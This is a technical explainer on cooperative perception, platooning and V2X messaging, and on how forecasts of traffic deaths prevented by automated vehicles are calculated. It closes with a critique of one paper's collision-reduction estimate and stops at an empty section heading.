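# Cooperative perception, platooning and the traffic deaths that automated vehicles could prevent

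## What are cooperative perception and platooning, and how is a safety benefit counted?

In cooperative perception, road users share sensor data so that a vehicle has information about objects its own sensors cannot detect. In platooning, vehicles drive in a line with short gaps under automatic control, and radio messages let them brake at almost the same time. Engineers have worked on both for years to save fuel and road space and to prevent crashes. Both also appear in forecasts of how many lives automated vehicles could save, although neither is the same as automation.

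### Automated vehicles and connected vehicles

An automated vehicle does the whole driving task, at least within set areas and conditions. It is driverless if no human driver supervises it. A connected vehicle exchanges messages with other vehicles or roadside equipment, whether a human or an automated system drives it.

A car can have connection or automation without the other. A human-driven car with a radio that receives hazard warnings from other cars is connected but not automated. A driverless taxi that relies on its own cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) is automated but not connected. Lo Cigno and Segata, in *Cooperative Driving* (2022), note that the engineering society SAE defined the industry's levels of driving automation without requiring communication. They regret this and argue that automated driving has to be cooperative. Elon Musk,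 the head of Tesla, has taken nearly the opposite view and called for cars that drive with cameras alone.

Much of the research does not clearly separate the effects of automation, data sharing and close following. *Advancing safety through connected and autonomous vehicles* (Taheri and colleagues, 2026) pooled 49 studies of "connected and autonomous vehicles", a category of cars that can communicate, ranging from those with a single driver-assistance function to those that need no driver. If such vehicles have fewer near-collisions in a simulation, the reason might be an automatic driver that reacts faster, the data the vehicles share, or the following distances the programmer chose, and a pooled figure cannot separate these causes.

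### Messages about oneself and messages about others

V2X, short for "vehicle to everything", is radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or other road users. V2X standards define two very different kinds of message, and their content matters a great deal for safety.

In the older type of message, the sender reports on itself. ETSI's *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, defines a message that gives the sender's position, motion, size and type. A vehicle sends it one to ten times a second. Within those limits, and if the radio channel has room, it sends a new message when it has moved more than 4 metres, turned more than 4 degrees or changed speed by more than half a metre per second since the last one. At 50 km/h a car covers 4 metres in about 0.3 seconds, so in steady town driving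 it sends roughly three messages a second. The specification does not allow receivers to forward the message. *Analysis of Message Generation Rules for Collective Perception* classes the Basic Safety Message, the American counterpart, as the same kind of status and position beacon.

The newer sort is a report about other things. Under ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), a vehicle or roadside station broadcasts a list of objects that its radar, lidar or cameras have detected, such as vehicles, pedestrians and animals, with data on how they are moving. ("Collective perception" is ETSI's name for cooperative perception.)

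Suppose a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a parked van. The driver of an approaching car cannot see past the van, but an oncoming car has a clear view. If the oncoming car sends only reports about itself, they won't reveal the pedestrian, but a list of the objects it has detected will. Such a list can also reveal an old car without a radio at a blind junction. Reports that cars send about themselves cannot reveal the pedestrian or the old car unless they are fitted with transmitters.

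This blocking of the line of sight is called occlusion. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, distinguish static occlusion by the vehicle's own body, such as a windscreen pillar, from dynamic occlusion by other road users, such as a truck in the next lane. Adding on-board sensors can eliminate static occlusion but does much less to reduce dynamic occlusion.

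The receiver needs no sensors of its own. ETSI (2019), in a study that preceded the standard, listed drivers, cyclists and pedestrians among the possible recipients. Its one firm requirement was that at least one nearby station have sensors. SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) also includes bicycles, pedestrians and infrastructure as participants, and lists driver assistance as a use. Cooperative perception could therefore help human drivers, so a benefit from it is not necessarily a benefit of automation.

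### Platoons

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow a leader at short gaps, controlled automatically with the help of radio messages. A human or an automated system may drive the leader. In a platoon of trucks, the third truck's radar measures only the distance to the second, so without radio the third truck starts to brake only once the second has slowed. With radio, every follower can receive the leader's braking signal at nearly the same moment. Lo Cigno and Segata call platooning without communication almost impossible. They estimate that emergency braking is still useful after a delay of 200 to 400 milliseconds but definitely too late after 2 to 3 seconds. At 80 km/h a truck travels about 7 metres in 0.3 seconds and 44 metres in 2 seconds.

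A platoon depends mostly on the older type of message, about each vehicle's own speed and braking, so it can work without cooperative perception. Quick reactions make a given gap safer, but the vehicles then follow each other more closely, which gives up some of that safety benefit.

### How many people die on the roads

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that keeps the national census of fatal crashes, estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, down from 39,254 in 2024 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles of travel, or one per 91 million miles. For January to June 2026, NHTSA estimates 16,750 deaths, 2.5% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, November 2026).

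WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) reports 1.16 million road deaths worldwide in 2025. More than half of those killed were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. According to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), 92% of road deaths occur in low- and middle-income countries, which have around 60% of the world's vehicles. Equipment that comes first to new cars in rich countries would be slow to reach the countries where most of these deaths occur.

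The number of traffic deaths depends on how long after a crash a death still counts. NHTSA includes people who die within 30 days, while the National Safety Council (NSC), an American non-profit, includes those who die within a year. For 2024, the NSC's figure was 42,789 deaths and NHTSA's was 39,254. The NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* reports 18,460 deaths for the half-year, 10% above the official estimate.

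### The measures of safety

Deaths matter most, but they are rare. In 2024 Americans drove about 84 million miles for each death and about 530,000 miles for each crash that the police recorded. A test fleet that covers 5 million miles would, at average rates, have nine such crashes and most likely no death. Researchers who want an answer sooner count something more common, and the trouble is that the more common things do not move in step with deaths. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) shows this for a single year:

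| Measure, United States | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 41,025 | 39,254 | −4.3% |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 1.26 | 1.19 | −5.6% |
| People injured | 2.44 million | 2.42 million | −0.8% (not significant) |
| Police-reported crashes | 6.14 million | 6.18 million | +0.7% (not significant) |
| Crashes with property damage only | 4.40 million | 4.47 million | +1.4% (not significant) |

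The death total comes from a census, but the injury and crash totals are estimates from a sample of police reports, so small changes in them may be noise. They also omit crashes that nobody reported to the police. The National Safety Council estimates that there were 13.1 million US crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, which is more than twice the police figure.

The percentages differ mainly because crashes differ in severity. About 72% of police-reported crashes in 2024 damaged only property, and about one in 170 was fatal. A device that prevented a fifth of the property-damage crashes and no others would reduce police-reported crashes by 14% without preventing any deaths. If it prevented only a fifth of the fatal crashes instead, the roads would be far safer, but the total number of crashes would drop by about 0.1%, too little to detect in the sample.

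The number of road deaths and the death rate also fell by different amounts. WHO's headline fall of 21% between 2011 and 2025 is in deaths per head of population. The number of deaths fell by 9%, according to *WHO new data* (2026) from iRAP, a charity that rates roads for safety. The rate fell further because the world's population grew by about 15%.

Simulations mostly count conflicts, encounters that would end in a collision unless someone brakes or swerves. Researchers usually identify them by time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present course and speed. For one car behind another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 14 metres per second, has a time to collision of 30 / 6 = 5 seconds. The program logs a conflict when the value drops below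 a threshold that the researcher sets. For crossing paths, researchers often use post-encroachment time instead, the interval between one vehicle leaving a point and another arriving there. Such quantities are called surrogate safety measures because they stand in for crash risk where crashes are too rare to count.

Taheri and colleagues put different studies on one scale with a "safety improvement rate":

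(conflicts without the vehicles − conflicts with them) / conflicts without them × 100%

Despite the name, this is a percentage fall in conflicts. Treating it as a percentage fall in deaths assumes that the conflicts removed are as dangerous as those that remain, which time to collision alone cannot show. A car moving at 2 metres per second towards a bumper 3 metres away has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. A car closing at 30 metres per second on a stationary queue 45 metres ahead has the same time to collision, but its crash could kill people, while the slower car's would leave only a scratch.

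Studies of cooperative perception often stop even earlier, at detection. Their standard score, average precision, measures how completely and accurately a system finds the objects in a scene. Wang and colleagues object that this score penalises every miss equally, whether or not the missed object is on a collision course, so it does not establish any fall in collision risk. Their alternative weights each moment of occlusion by k × Δv / d², where Δv is the relative speed, d the distance and k a coefficient that depends on the type of encounter. (Δv / d would be the inverse of time to collision; dividing by d again makes the weight fall faster with distance.) They cap the weight at 1 and add it up for as long as the view stays blocked, so a result of 100 milliseconds is equivalent to a tenth of a second at maximum risk. This is closer to what a safety analyst wants, but it is still a surrogate.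 It also favours cooperative perception, because it sets the risk to zero as soon as the view is clear, even though drivers also hit things they can see.

### The accounting behind every projection

Forecasts of lives saved differ in detail but rest on one product:

deaths prevented = expected deaths × share of travel by equipped vehicles × share of deaths the technology can address × effectiveness

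Effectiveness here means the fraction of the relevant deaths that the technology prevents where it is in use. For example, there were 36,640 US traffic deaths in 2025. If equipped vehicles did a quarter of all driving, and the technology addressed only pedestrian deaths (18% of the total in 2024) and prevented half of those, it would prevent 36,640 × 0.25 × 0.18 × 0.5, or about 820 deaths. A technology that "halves pedestrian deaths" would then lower the national toll by a little over 2%. The quarter and the half are invented for this example. If each of the last three factors could be half or double the value used here, the result could be anywhere from about 100 to 6,600 deaths.

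Expected deaths are measured for past years but have to be forecast for future ones, and a forecast can be wrong within a few years. An analyst who had used the 43,230 US deaths of 2021 as the baseline for 2025 would have overstated the lives saved by 18%, even with a correct estimate of the technology's effect.

The share of travel can in principle be counted today, but for any later year it has to be assumed. Travel is a better basis than the number of vehicles, because a taxi on the road all day meets more hazards than a car that is parked most of the day. But the share of travel overstates how often systems that depend on messages between vehicles can work, because both vehicles need the equipment. If a tenth of vehicles have it and they mix at random, both vehicles will have it in one encounter out of a hundred.

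Crash records supply part of the addressable share. NHTSA attributes 30% of US deaths in 2024 to crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver and 29% to crashes that involved speeding, but the two groups overlap, so the percentages should not be added. Such categories rarely match what a technology does. The 18% for pedestrians is only a ceiling for the pedestrian deaths that cooperative perception could address, since many of those pedestrians were not hidden from the driver. For truck platoons, the ceiling depends on which deaths are counted. Crashes involving large trucks killed 5,340 people in 2024, 14% of the total. But platooning mainly guards against one truck running into the next, and only 360 truck occupants, under 1% of the total, died in multi-vehicle crashes of any kind. Forecasters have to judge where the right figure lies between the two. Some instead use the share of crashes attributed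 to human error, which is much larger and disputed.

Effectiveness is the hardest factor to measure. The average death rate is one per 91 million miles, so even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 270 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below average. Until a technology has been driven that far, estimates of its effect on deaths come from expert judgement, less severe crashes or simulated conflicts, with the conversion problems described above. The estimate should also be net of any crashes the technology causes.

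A forecaster also cannot add up the effectiveness of several technologies, because that would count some prevented deaths more than once. If automation prevented 50% of a group of deaths and shared data prevented 30% of the rest, the two together would prevent 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 65%, rather than 80%. Even 65% may be too high if the 30% comes from a trial with human drivers, since the crashes that an automated vehicle fails to avoid are unlikely to be easy to prevent.

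## How does shared sensor data reveal what a vehicle cannot see?

In the example of the parked van, an oncoming car detects a pedestrian whom an approaching car cannot see. The approaching car can brake for her only after it has received a radio message and calculated her position. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, divide the receiver's work into alignment, association and fusion. They describe vehicles that exchange lists of detected objects, the form of sharing used in the ETSI and SAE standards.

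### From detection to braking

The oncoming car first uses more than one measurement to build a track of the pedestrian, which is an estimate of her position and speed together with its uncertainty. In the simulation by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, each sensor takes a measurement every 100 milliseconds, and the first measurement only starts the tracking filter. The car then broadcasts the track with the time of measurement.

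Alignment converts the track to the receiver's own coordinates. The message gives the pedestrian's position relative to the oncoming car, so the receiver adds the oncoming car's satellite position to locate her on the road. The receiver also has to allow for the age of the data, because in 100 milliseconds a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 centimetres and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres.

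Association determines whether the reported object is already on the receiver's list. The program measures the distance between each pair of tracks and groups the closest ones first, but never puts two tracks from the same sensor into one group. The approaching car has no track of the pedestrian, so the program adds her to the list as a new object. If a second car reports her too, the program should put both reports in one group. If it doesn't, the approaching car's list will contain her twice.

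Fusion then merges each group into one estimate. A simple method weights each report by the inverse of its variance, so a report with a typical error of 0.5 metres counts sixteen times as much as one with an error of 2 metres. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be, because a sender may already have mixed other vehicles' data into its own. Mohammadisarab and colleagues therefore use covariance intersection, which combines the uncertainty matrices P₁ and P₂ of two reports as

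P⁻¹ = wP₁⁻¹ + (1 − w)P₂⁻¹

and chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, that leaves the least uncertainty. Since the weights add up to 1, two copies of the same report give no more certainty than one.

The driving decision comes last. Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *ITS Fairy*, tested it in a simulation with a roadside server, and left the cars' collision-avoidance program unchanged. The server gathers status messages and object lists from all vehicles, and picks out the objects missing from each vehicle's own list. It then projects the vehicle and the missing object forward at constant velocity. If r is their relative position and u their relative velocity, they are closest after

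t = −(r · u) / (u · u)

seconds, at a distance of |r + ut|. The server sends the object only if they would pass within 5 metres of each other in the next 10 seconds. The vehicle adds the object to its list, repeats the calculation and chooses its own response.

In one test, two cars approached a merge with a building between their lanes, and each computed the time left until they would be closest to each other. Without the server, the median of the shortest such times was at most 0.08 seconds at speeds from 40 to 120 km/h. With the server, it was 3.8 seconds at 120 km/h and more than 7 seconds at 40 to 70 km/h. Unassisted cars braked hard, often to a full stop, while assisted cars slowed gradually. But both cars were reporting their own positions to the server, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would detect pedestrians or hidden cars that have no radio.

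### Raw data, features or finished detections

Vehicles can share their data at three stages of processing. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue*, and Zheng, Ye and Yang, in *Planning-oriented Cooperative Perception among Heterogeneous Vehicles*, describe much the same trade-offs:

| What the sender shares | Usual name | What the receiver can do with it | Main weaknesses |
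|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Early fusion | Run its own detector, and find objects that the sender's detector missed | Very large messages; needs close synchronisation |
| Features computed by a neural network | Intermediate fusion | Combine evidence from several vehicles before deciding what is there | Needs matching networks; sensitive to calibration errors |
| Finished detections | Late fusion | Add the objects to its own list | Cannot recover what the sender missed; takes over false detections |

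Sharing features requires vehicles to have matching networks, and Zheng and colleagues point out that two carmakers are unlikely to install the same one. In *AutoCast*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2021) also object that the receiver may want the data for several tasks, such as detecting objects or planning a path, and the features may not suit them all. They also prefer raw data to finished detections, because detections can be no better than the sender's detector, and the average precision of popular detectors varies by 8%.

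Raw sensor data is too large to send in full. *AutoCast* reports that a 64-beam lidar produces 2.2 million points a second and that the 200 or so points on a nearby truck take up 38.4 kilobits. At that rate, the full stream would be about 420 megabits a second, while the radios of the time had a nominal capacity of 10. Qiu and colleagues therefore send only the points on moving objects that matter to the receiver and are hidden from it. They calculate that 10 megabits a second is enough to send the points for about 25 nearby vehicles every 100 milliseconds.

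Real links have turned out slower. In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) drove three cars past a roadside unit, all with commercial C-V2X radios (V2X based on mobile-phone standards), and measured how much data the radios could carry. For one of the systems they tested, the throughput works out at 1.6 megabits a second, enough to send the points of about four nearby vehicles every 100 milliseconds.

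They also tested six systems that share features. V2VNet needed the most data, 10 megabytes from each partner per frame (one sweep of the sensors), and a frame from three partners took 107 seconds to arrive. Its average precision, by a lenient standard of overlap, fell from 0.81 on an unlimited network to 0.32 on the real one. Standard detectors using only one car's own data did better, scoring 0.34 to 0.38. CoSDH needed the least data, 59.5 kilobytes from each partner. Its messages took 0.3 seconds to arrive from one partner and 0.9 seconds from three, and its score fell only from 0.81 to 0.75.

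Most of what a nearby vehicle detects is irrelevant to the next manoeuvre, so several groups have tried sending less. The system by Zheng and colleagues assumes there is a vehicle at the edge of each hidden area, on the course most likely to cause a collision, and estimates how much that vehicle would raise the risk of the planned path. It then requests raw data for only the riskiest areas. In simulated overtaking, left turns and red-light running, it completed more trips successfully than two feature-sharing systems did, using 3 to 10% as much data.

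Ma and colleagues use a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text, to judge whether a blind spot matters for the intended manoeuvre. If it does, the car queries one neighbour with a suitable view. The model was right in just over 80% of cases, which is low for a safety function, since a car that sends no query gets no information about the hidden area. The choice of neighbour also matters. In *Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication*, Sarlak, Amin and Razi (2025) chose neighbours by their view and the quality of their radio link, and improved pedestrian detection in simulation by about 10% over a car working alone.

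### A left turn across hidden traffic

*Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much a blocked view reduces safety in an ordinary left turn. An automated car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Cars queuing to turn left from the opposite direction block its view of the lane where oncoming traffic drives straight on. The automated car could therefore start to turn just before an oncoming car comes into view.

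The oncoming driver, a human, first sees the turning car at a distance d from the place where their paths cross. During the reaction time ρ the oncoming car travels vρ, where v is its speed. It then needs another v²/2a to stop, where a is its deceleration. It stops in time only if

v² ≤ 2a(d − vρ)

which gives a highest safe speed of

v = −aρ + √(a²ρ² + 2ad)

Shetty and colleagues put d at 12 metres, based on typical lane and vehicle sizes. With a deceleration of 4 m/s² and a very quick reaction of 0.7 seconds, the limit is 7.4 metres per second, or about 17 mph. They consider 1.5 seconds more typical, which lowers the limit to about 12 mph. A car at a typical 30 mph would then need 43 metres to stop. Harder braking raises the limit, but a car at 30 mph with a 1.5-second reaction still could not stop in time at any deceleration they tried.

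Their remedy is a roadside sensor that detects the oncoming car 56 metres before the crossing point. If the oncoming driver receives a warning at that distance, the same formula gives very different limits:

| Distance at which the driver learns of the turning car | Reaction time | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0.7 s | 17 mph (27 km/h) |
| 12 m | 1.5 s | 12 mph (20 km/h) |
| 56 m | 1.5 s | 36 mph (58 km/h) |
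| 56 m | 2.5 s | 30 mph (48 km/h) |

Sending the detection to the turning car is simpler, since that car then waits and nobody has to brake. The warning must still cover every car that could arrive during the turn. If the turn takes 4 seconds (a figure chosen for illustration), a car at 30 mph covers 54 metres in that time, so the sensor needs to reach about that far upstream. Each tenth of a second of delay adds 1.3 metres to the required range.

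A careful car can wait for the queue to clear before turning, or creep forward until its sensors have a view past it, as human drivers do. A lidar mounted a foot above the roof of a typical sedan also has a view over other sedans, but not over anything taller than 68 inches (1.7 metres), such as a pickup truck. Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, has turned this kind of caution into a framework called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Under it, a car attempts only manoeuvres that are safe wherever unseen road users could reasonably be and whatever they could reasonably do.

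Shetty and colleagues answer that such caution holds up traffic. To estimate the delay, they assume the car accepts a risk of about 1.4 collisions per 100,000 turns, their estimate for the San Francisco junction with the most crashes of this type. The car does not know how busy the hidden lane is, so it watches until it can be confident that traffic is light enough. If oncoming cars travel at 25 mph, it would have to watch for 443 seconds, more than seven minutes, without one passing.

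That wait assumes the car is allowed only a 1-in-10,000 chance of wrongly concluding that the lane is quiet. At a more usual 1 in 20, the wait falls to about 144 seconds, which is still long for a driver at a traffic light. A fleet that used the junction every day could also store typical traffic flows, but this would help only on quiet roads, because the turn meets the risk limit only if cars pass less often than about once every 48 seconds.

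The case against turning blind is therefore strong, but the case against creeping forward is weaker, because the calculation holds d at 12 metres and d increases as the car edges forward. How far the car can move without blocking the oncoming lane depends on the junction.

A similar argument applies to merging onto a freeway. On US Highway 101, merging cars had gaps of about 27 to 43 metres, but a car would need 76 to 94 metres to guard against the worst behaviour of the vehicles in front and behind. Human drivers use the smaller gaps every day and rarely crash, so guaranteeing safety would require a much stricter standard than people meet.

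When the other party is a pedestrian, a car has less chance to wait and can expect less help in avoiding a collision. In one case, a car turning left at 15 mph first detects a pedestrian when it is 4 metres from the pedestrian's path, but it would need 5.6 metres to stop even if it reacted instantly. If inattentive pedestrians arrive at random about once a minute, the estimated chance of a conflict that neither braking nor accelerating would avoid is 1.25%. A sensor that watches the crossing could warn the car earlier.

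### Actual and perceived safety

Avedisov and colleagues distinguish the actual safety of a lane change from its perceived safety. Actual safety depends on the positions and speeds of all the vehicles. Perceived safety is judged the same way, but only from the vehicles that the driver or computer has detected.

Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second is about to move into the left lane, where a truck hides a second car 30 metres behind it, travelling at 35 metres per second. The lane looks empty, so perceived safety is high, but the second car would reach the first in 3 seconds. Sharing a detection of the second car lowers perceived safety to match the actual danger. Actual safety improves only if the first car then stays in its lane or the second slows down.

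The computer can also falsely detect an object in an empty lane. The car then waits or brakes unnecessarily, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash.

Sharing sensor data can make driving safer but make measured safety look worse, because a car that detects more vehicles will log more conflicts. A study that counts only detected conflicts would therefore be biased against cooperative perception. A study can also be biased in its favour. In the *ITS Fairy* simulation, the time to closest approach can be calculated only once the car has both vehicles on its list. An unassisted car detects the other vehicle late, so it always records a short time. As Wang, Karlsson and colleagues acknowledge, a value near zero could mean a collision or a car that stopped just in time. The extra seconds of warning they report measure an improvement in information, and counting collisions would require the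 true positions of both cars.

### Late, lost and misplaced data

The 2025 survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* lists 100 milliseconds as the maximum delay for warnings such as those about an approaching emergency vehicle. None of the six feature-sharing systems in *CooperScene* delivered a frame that quickly. CoSDH's delay was 893 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 12 metres, the full sight distance in the left-turn example.

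Yang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Fresh, Not Full*, found that the delay reduced CoSDH's average precision from 23.8 to 17.0 on a scale of 100, by a strict standard of overlap. On a separate set of recordings, a delay of one frame (a tenth of a second) already caused about half of the loss. In one scene, a vehicle moved 5.6 metres while the message was in transit. The system missed the vehicle and falsely detected one where it had been.

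Yang and colleagues regained about 80% of the accuracy lost to late messages while sending 6% of the original data. They kept the late messages as a background and added a small stream of timely updates for the parts of the scene that had changed since. Updates chosen by how confident the sender was of an object regained less than 5%, which was less than updates chosen at random did, because a parked car that the sender detects with confidence is usually still where the old message put it. To find the changes, the sender keeps an exact copy of the receiver's current data. The method also assumes that each vehicle has the other's exact relative position in every frame.

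Other results suggest that delay matters less. *OmniV2X* (2026) tested a system that plans a car's path directly from shared data. With 500 milliseconds of added delay, the planned path was off by 0.85 metres on average, only slightly more than without the delay. But even if the average error over ordinary traffic is small, errors could be large in the few moments that matter for crashes, when a hidden road user appears.

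Shared sensor data can remain useful even when many messages are lost, as long as others follow soon. In the highway simulation by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, only 35% of messages arrived from 500 metres away, but the share of vehicles that a car could locate at that distance fell by only about 8%. On average, 3.4 vehicles reported each object, so at least one report usually got through. Wang, Karlsson and colleagues dropped 80% of the server's messages at random. When the server checked for hidden conflicts ten times a second, the median warning time at 120 km/h was still 3.6 seconds. When it checked once a second, almost all the benefit disappeared at that speed, because a car travels 33 metres between checks. Real losses tend to come in runs, for example while a building blocks the signal, and a run of losses can leave too long a gap between messages even when they are sent frequently.

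Position errors can make one vehicle appear as two. If two cars report the same vehicle but one of them has its own location wrong, the reported positions may be too far apart for the association program to match. The receiver then registers a ghost next to the real vehicle. With a typical satellite positioning error of 2 metres, Mohammadisarab and colleagues found about one ghost in every 50-metre band of distance from the car. When the sensors were also very poor, with a typical error of 5 metres for an object 100 metres away, there were about four per band.

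Simulations can conceal the effect of errors in shared data. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) compared one simulated and two real datasets. The simulated dataset had exact positions for roadside units and so many partners that corrupting one partner's data lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. On the real data, cooperation added 7 to 15 points over working alone, although this was a gain in detection, not in crashes avoided.

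### Forged data

A sender can also transmit false data on purpose. Digital signatures show that a message comes from a registered vehicle and that nobody altered it in transit, but not that its contents are true. Most defences therefore compare reports from several vehicles and reject those that conflict with the rest.

Such comparisons work best against large lies, such as an invented car in an empty lane. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) found that existing defences caught fewer than 13% of small shifts in the reported position of a real vehicle. Their new defence, which examines the data around each object that matters to the driving decision, caught 58 to 84% but raised false alarms on 5% of honest data. If that rate applied separately to each of ten messages a second, an honest sender would trigger a false alarm about every two seconds,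 so a car could not simply block a sender at the first alarm. A defence that compares reports can also wrongly exclude an honest vehicle, as *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes.

Another approach limits what shared data can make a car do. In the design of *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, an outside warning can only make the car slow down gently. Every other safety-critical action needs confirmation from the car's own sensors. A forged warning then causes some delay and discomfort, and an all-clear has no effect, whether forged or true. At the left turn, a car built this way could wait because of a warning, but it could not go sooner because a roadside sensor reported an empty lane. Sharing would make the car safer but would not recover the traffic flow that Shetty and colleagues want to save.

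### Road users whom no participant detects

Even perfect sharing cannot reveal a road user whom no participant's sensors detect. In the highway simulation, a car on its own located about 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres. With error-free sharing it located about 98%, and no participant had detected the remaining 2%. That simulation had a straight road with no pedestrians, and half of all vehicles shared data. In one of the real datasets in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, the vehicle had no partner to share data with in 27% of frames.

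An empty list of objects may therefore mean either that the hidden area is clear or that no sensor covers it. A car can treat the area as clear only if the sender also reports which area its sensors cover and those sensors would have detected a pedestrian there.

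## Does sharing sensor data reduce crashes?

Between 2015 and 2022, three US pilot projects fitted radios to more than 4,000 vehicles that drove on public roads. Their official evaluations report changes in how people drove but no fall in crashes. The vehicles mostly sent messages about themselves, so the evidence on shared sensor data comes instead from detection scores, simulated driving and tests with a few cars.

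Detection scores, simulations and tests with real cars each leave out something that matters for crashes. Detection scores don't measure driving. Simulations include driving, but their designers decide how often a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. Test cars use real sensors and radios, but the tests are run so that the cars don't collide.

### Detection at a real intersection

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, measured how much roadside sensors add to a car's own detection at an intersection in Garching, near Munich. They used TUMTraf, a public benchmark with recordings from a car's front camera and lidar and from cameras and a lidar beside the road. They ran versions of one detector, CoopDet3D, on the car's data alone and on the car and roadside data together, which it combines as neural-network features.

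The usual score counts a detection as correct if the detected box overlaps the true one enough. A box that is a metre too far away can overlap as much as one that is a metre too near, although only the box that is too far away would make the car brake late. Liao and colleagues therefore weight each point of the true object by

(D / r)^α

where D is the distance from the car to the object's centre, r is the distance to the point, and α sets how strongly the near side counts. With α = 2, the near end of a 10-metre truck centred 20 metres ahead has a weight of 1.8 and the far end 0.6, so a detected box that misses the near end loses more than one that misses the far end.

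The table gives average precision on a scale of 100:

| Sensors | Ordinary overlap: car alone | Ordinary overlap: with roadside data | Safety-weighted: car alone | Safety-weighted: with roadside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 28.56 | 54.11 | 30.98 | 43.33 |
| Lidar | 56.98 | 67.49 | 55.09 | 55.76 |
| Both | 61.92 | 71.11 | 60.94 | 68.44 |

With both kinds of sensor, cooperation raises the safety-weighted score from 60.94 to 68.44. With lidar alone, the roadside data adds 10.5 points when scored by ordinary overlap but only 0.7 by the safety-weighted measure. The cooperative detectors score higher in every comparison, but they place some objects too far from the car. In one recorded scene, the cooperative lidar detector removed several false detections but placed the vehicle directly ahead slightly too far away. Liao and colleagues suggest that training with the weighted overlap could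 correct this bias, but they have not yet tried it on cooperative detectors.

A larger limitation is that these scores leave out every object that was fully hidden from the car, so the pedestrian behind the parked van would not count. The 7.5-point gain therefore measures how much roadside sensors improve detection of objects the car could at least partly see. That improvement is useful, but it is not the main reason for sharing sensor data.

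Partly blocked views are very common and most of them are harmless, so a higher detection score need not mean fewer crashes. Qiu and colleagues found that 53% of the 204,000 labelled pedestrians in nuScenes, a large set of driving recordings, were at least partly blocked from view.

### From a detection score to collisions per year

Liao and colleagues go on to estimate how many collisions sharing would prevent at an intersection. They start with 1.5 collisions per million entering vehicles and 20,000 vehicles a day, which gives 10.95 collisions a year with human drivers. They then assume that automated vehicles halve this to 5.48. For the effect of sharing, they use a linear regression:

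change in collisions = β × change in score

β = ρ × σ(collisions) / σ(score)

Here ρ is the correlation between score and collisions, and each σ is a standard deviation. They set ρ at −0.8, σ(score) at 5 and σ(collisions) at √5.48, or 2.34. The change in score is the 7.5 points from the intersection data. This gives

−0.8 × (2.34 / 5) × 7.5 = −2.81

so sharing would cut collisions from 5.48 to 2.67 a year, or by 51%.

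Only the 7.5 points were measured at the intersection. The formula for β is valid when the correlation and both standard deviations describe the same set of paired observations, such as the scores and collision rates of 20 detectors. Here, each comes from a different source. The correlation is a cautious estimate based on an earlier simulation, in which two related safety scores had correlations of 0.81 and 0.93 with collision rates. The standard deviation of 5 is typical for scores on a benchmark.

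The √5.48 is the least suitable of these inputs. It is the standard deviation of a Poisson distribution, which measures how much a yearly count varies by chance when the underlying risk stays the same. An intersection that averages 5.48 collisions a year would have three in some years and eight in others even if every car had an identical detector. Better detection cannot explain any of that variation, but a correlation of −0.8 implies that it explains 64%.

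With these inputs, the fall in collisions is always 1.2 × √μ, where μ is the expected number without sharing, so the percentage reduction depends on the length of the period counted. Over ten years, the same intersection would have 54.8 collisions without sharing, and the formula gives a reduction of 8.9, or 16%. Over one month, it would have 0.46 collisions, and the formula gives a reduction of 0.81, which is larger than the expected total.

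The most hopeful result in the analysis also comes from the square root. Liao and colleagues calculate that if automation left only 1.44 collisions a year, sharing could eliminate them. But the figure is 1.44 only because 1.2 × √μ equals μ when μ is 1.2 squared, and for any smaller positive value the formula predicts fewer than zero collisions.

The paper also makes an error in one of its alternative cases. If automation prevents only 30% of collisions, 7.67 remain, and the formula gives a reduction of 3.32. That would leave about 4.3 collisions, a cut of 43%, but the paper reports 3.32 as the number remaining, a cut of 56.7%. With the correction, sharing sensor data prevents 43%, 51% and 66% of the remaining collisions when automation has prevented 30%, 50% and 70%. The percentages rise because of the square root in the formula, not because of anything about traffic.

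Other choices would have changed the estimate just as much. For the lidar-only detectors, whose score rises by 0.67 points, the same calculation gives a cut of 5%. Liao and colleagues acknowledge relying on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop simulation and long-term field studies. Forecasts should not use their 51% figure as the effectiveness of cooperative perception.

### Simulated hazards

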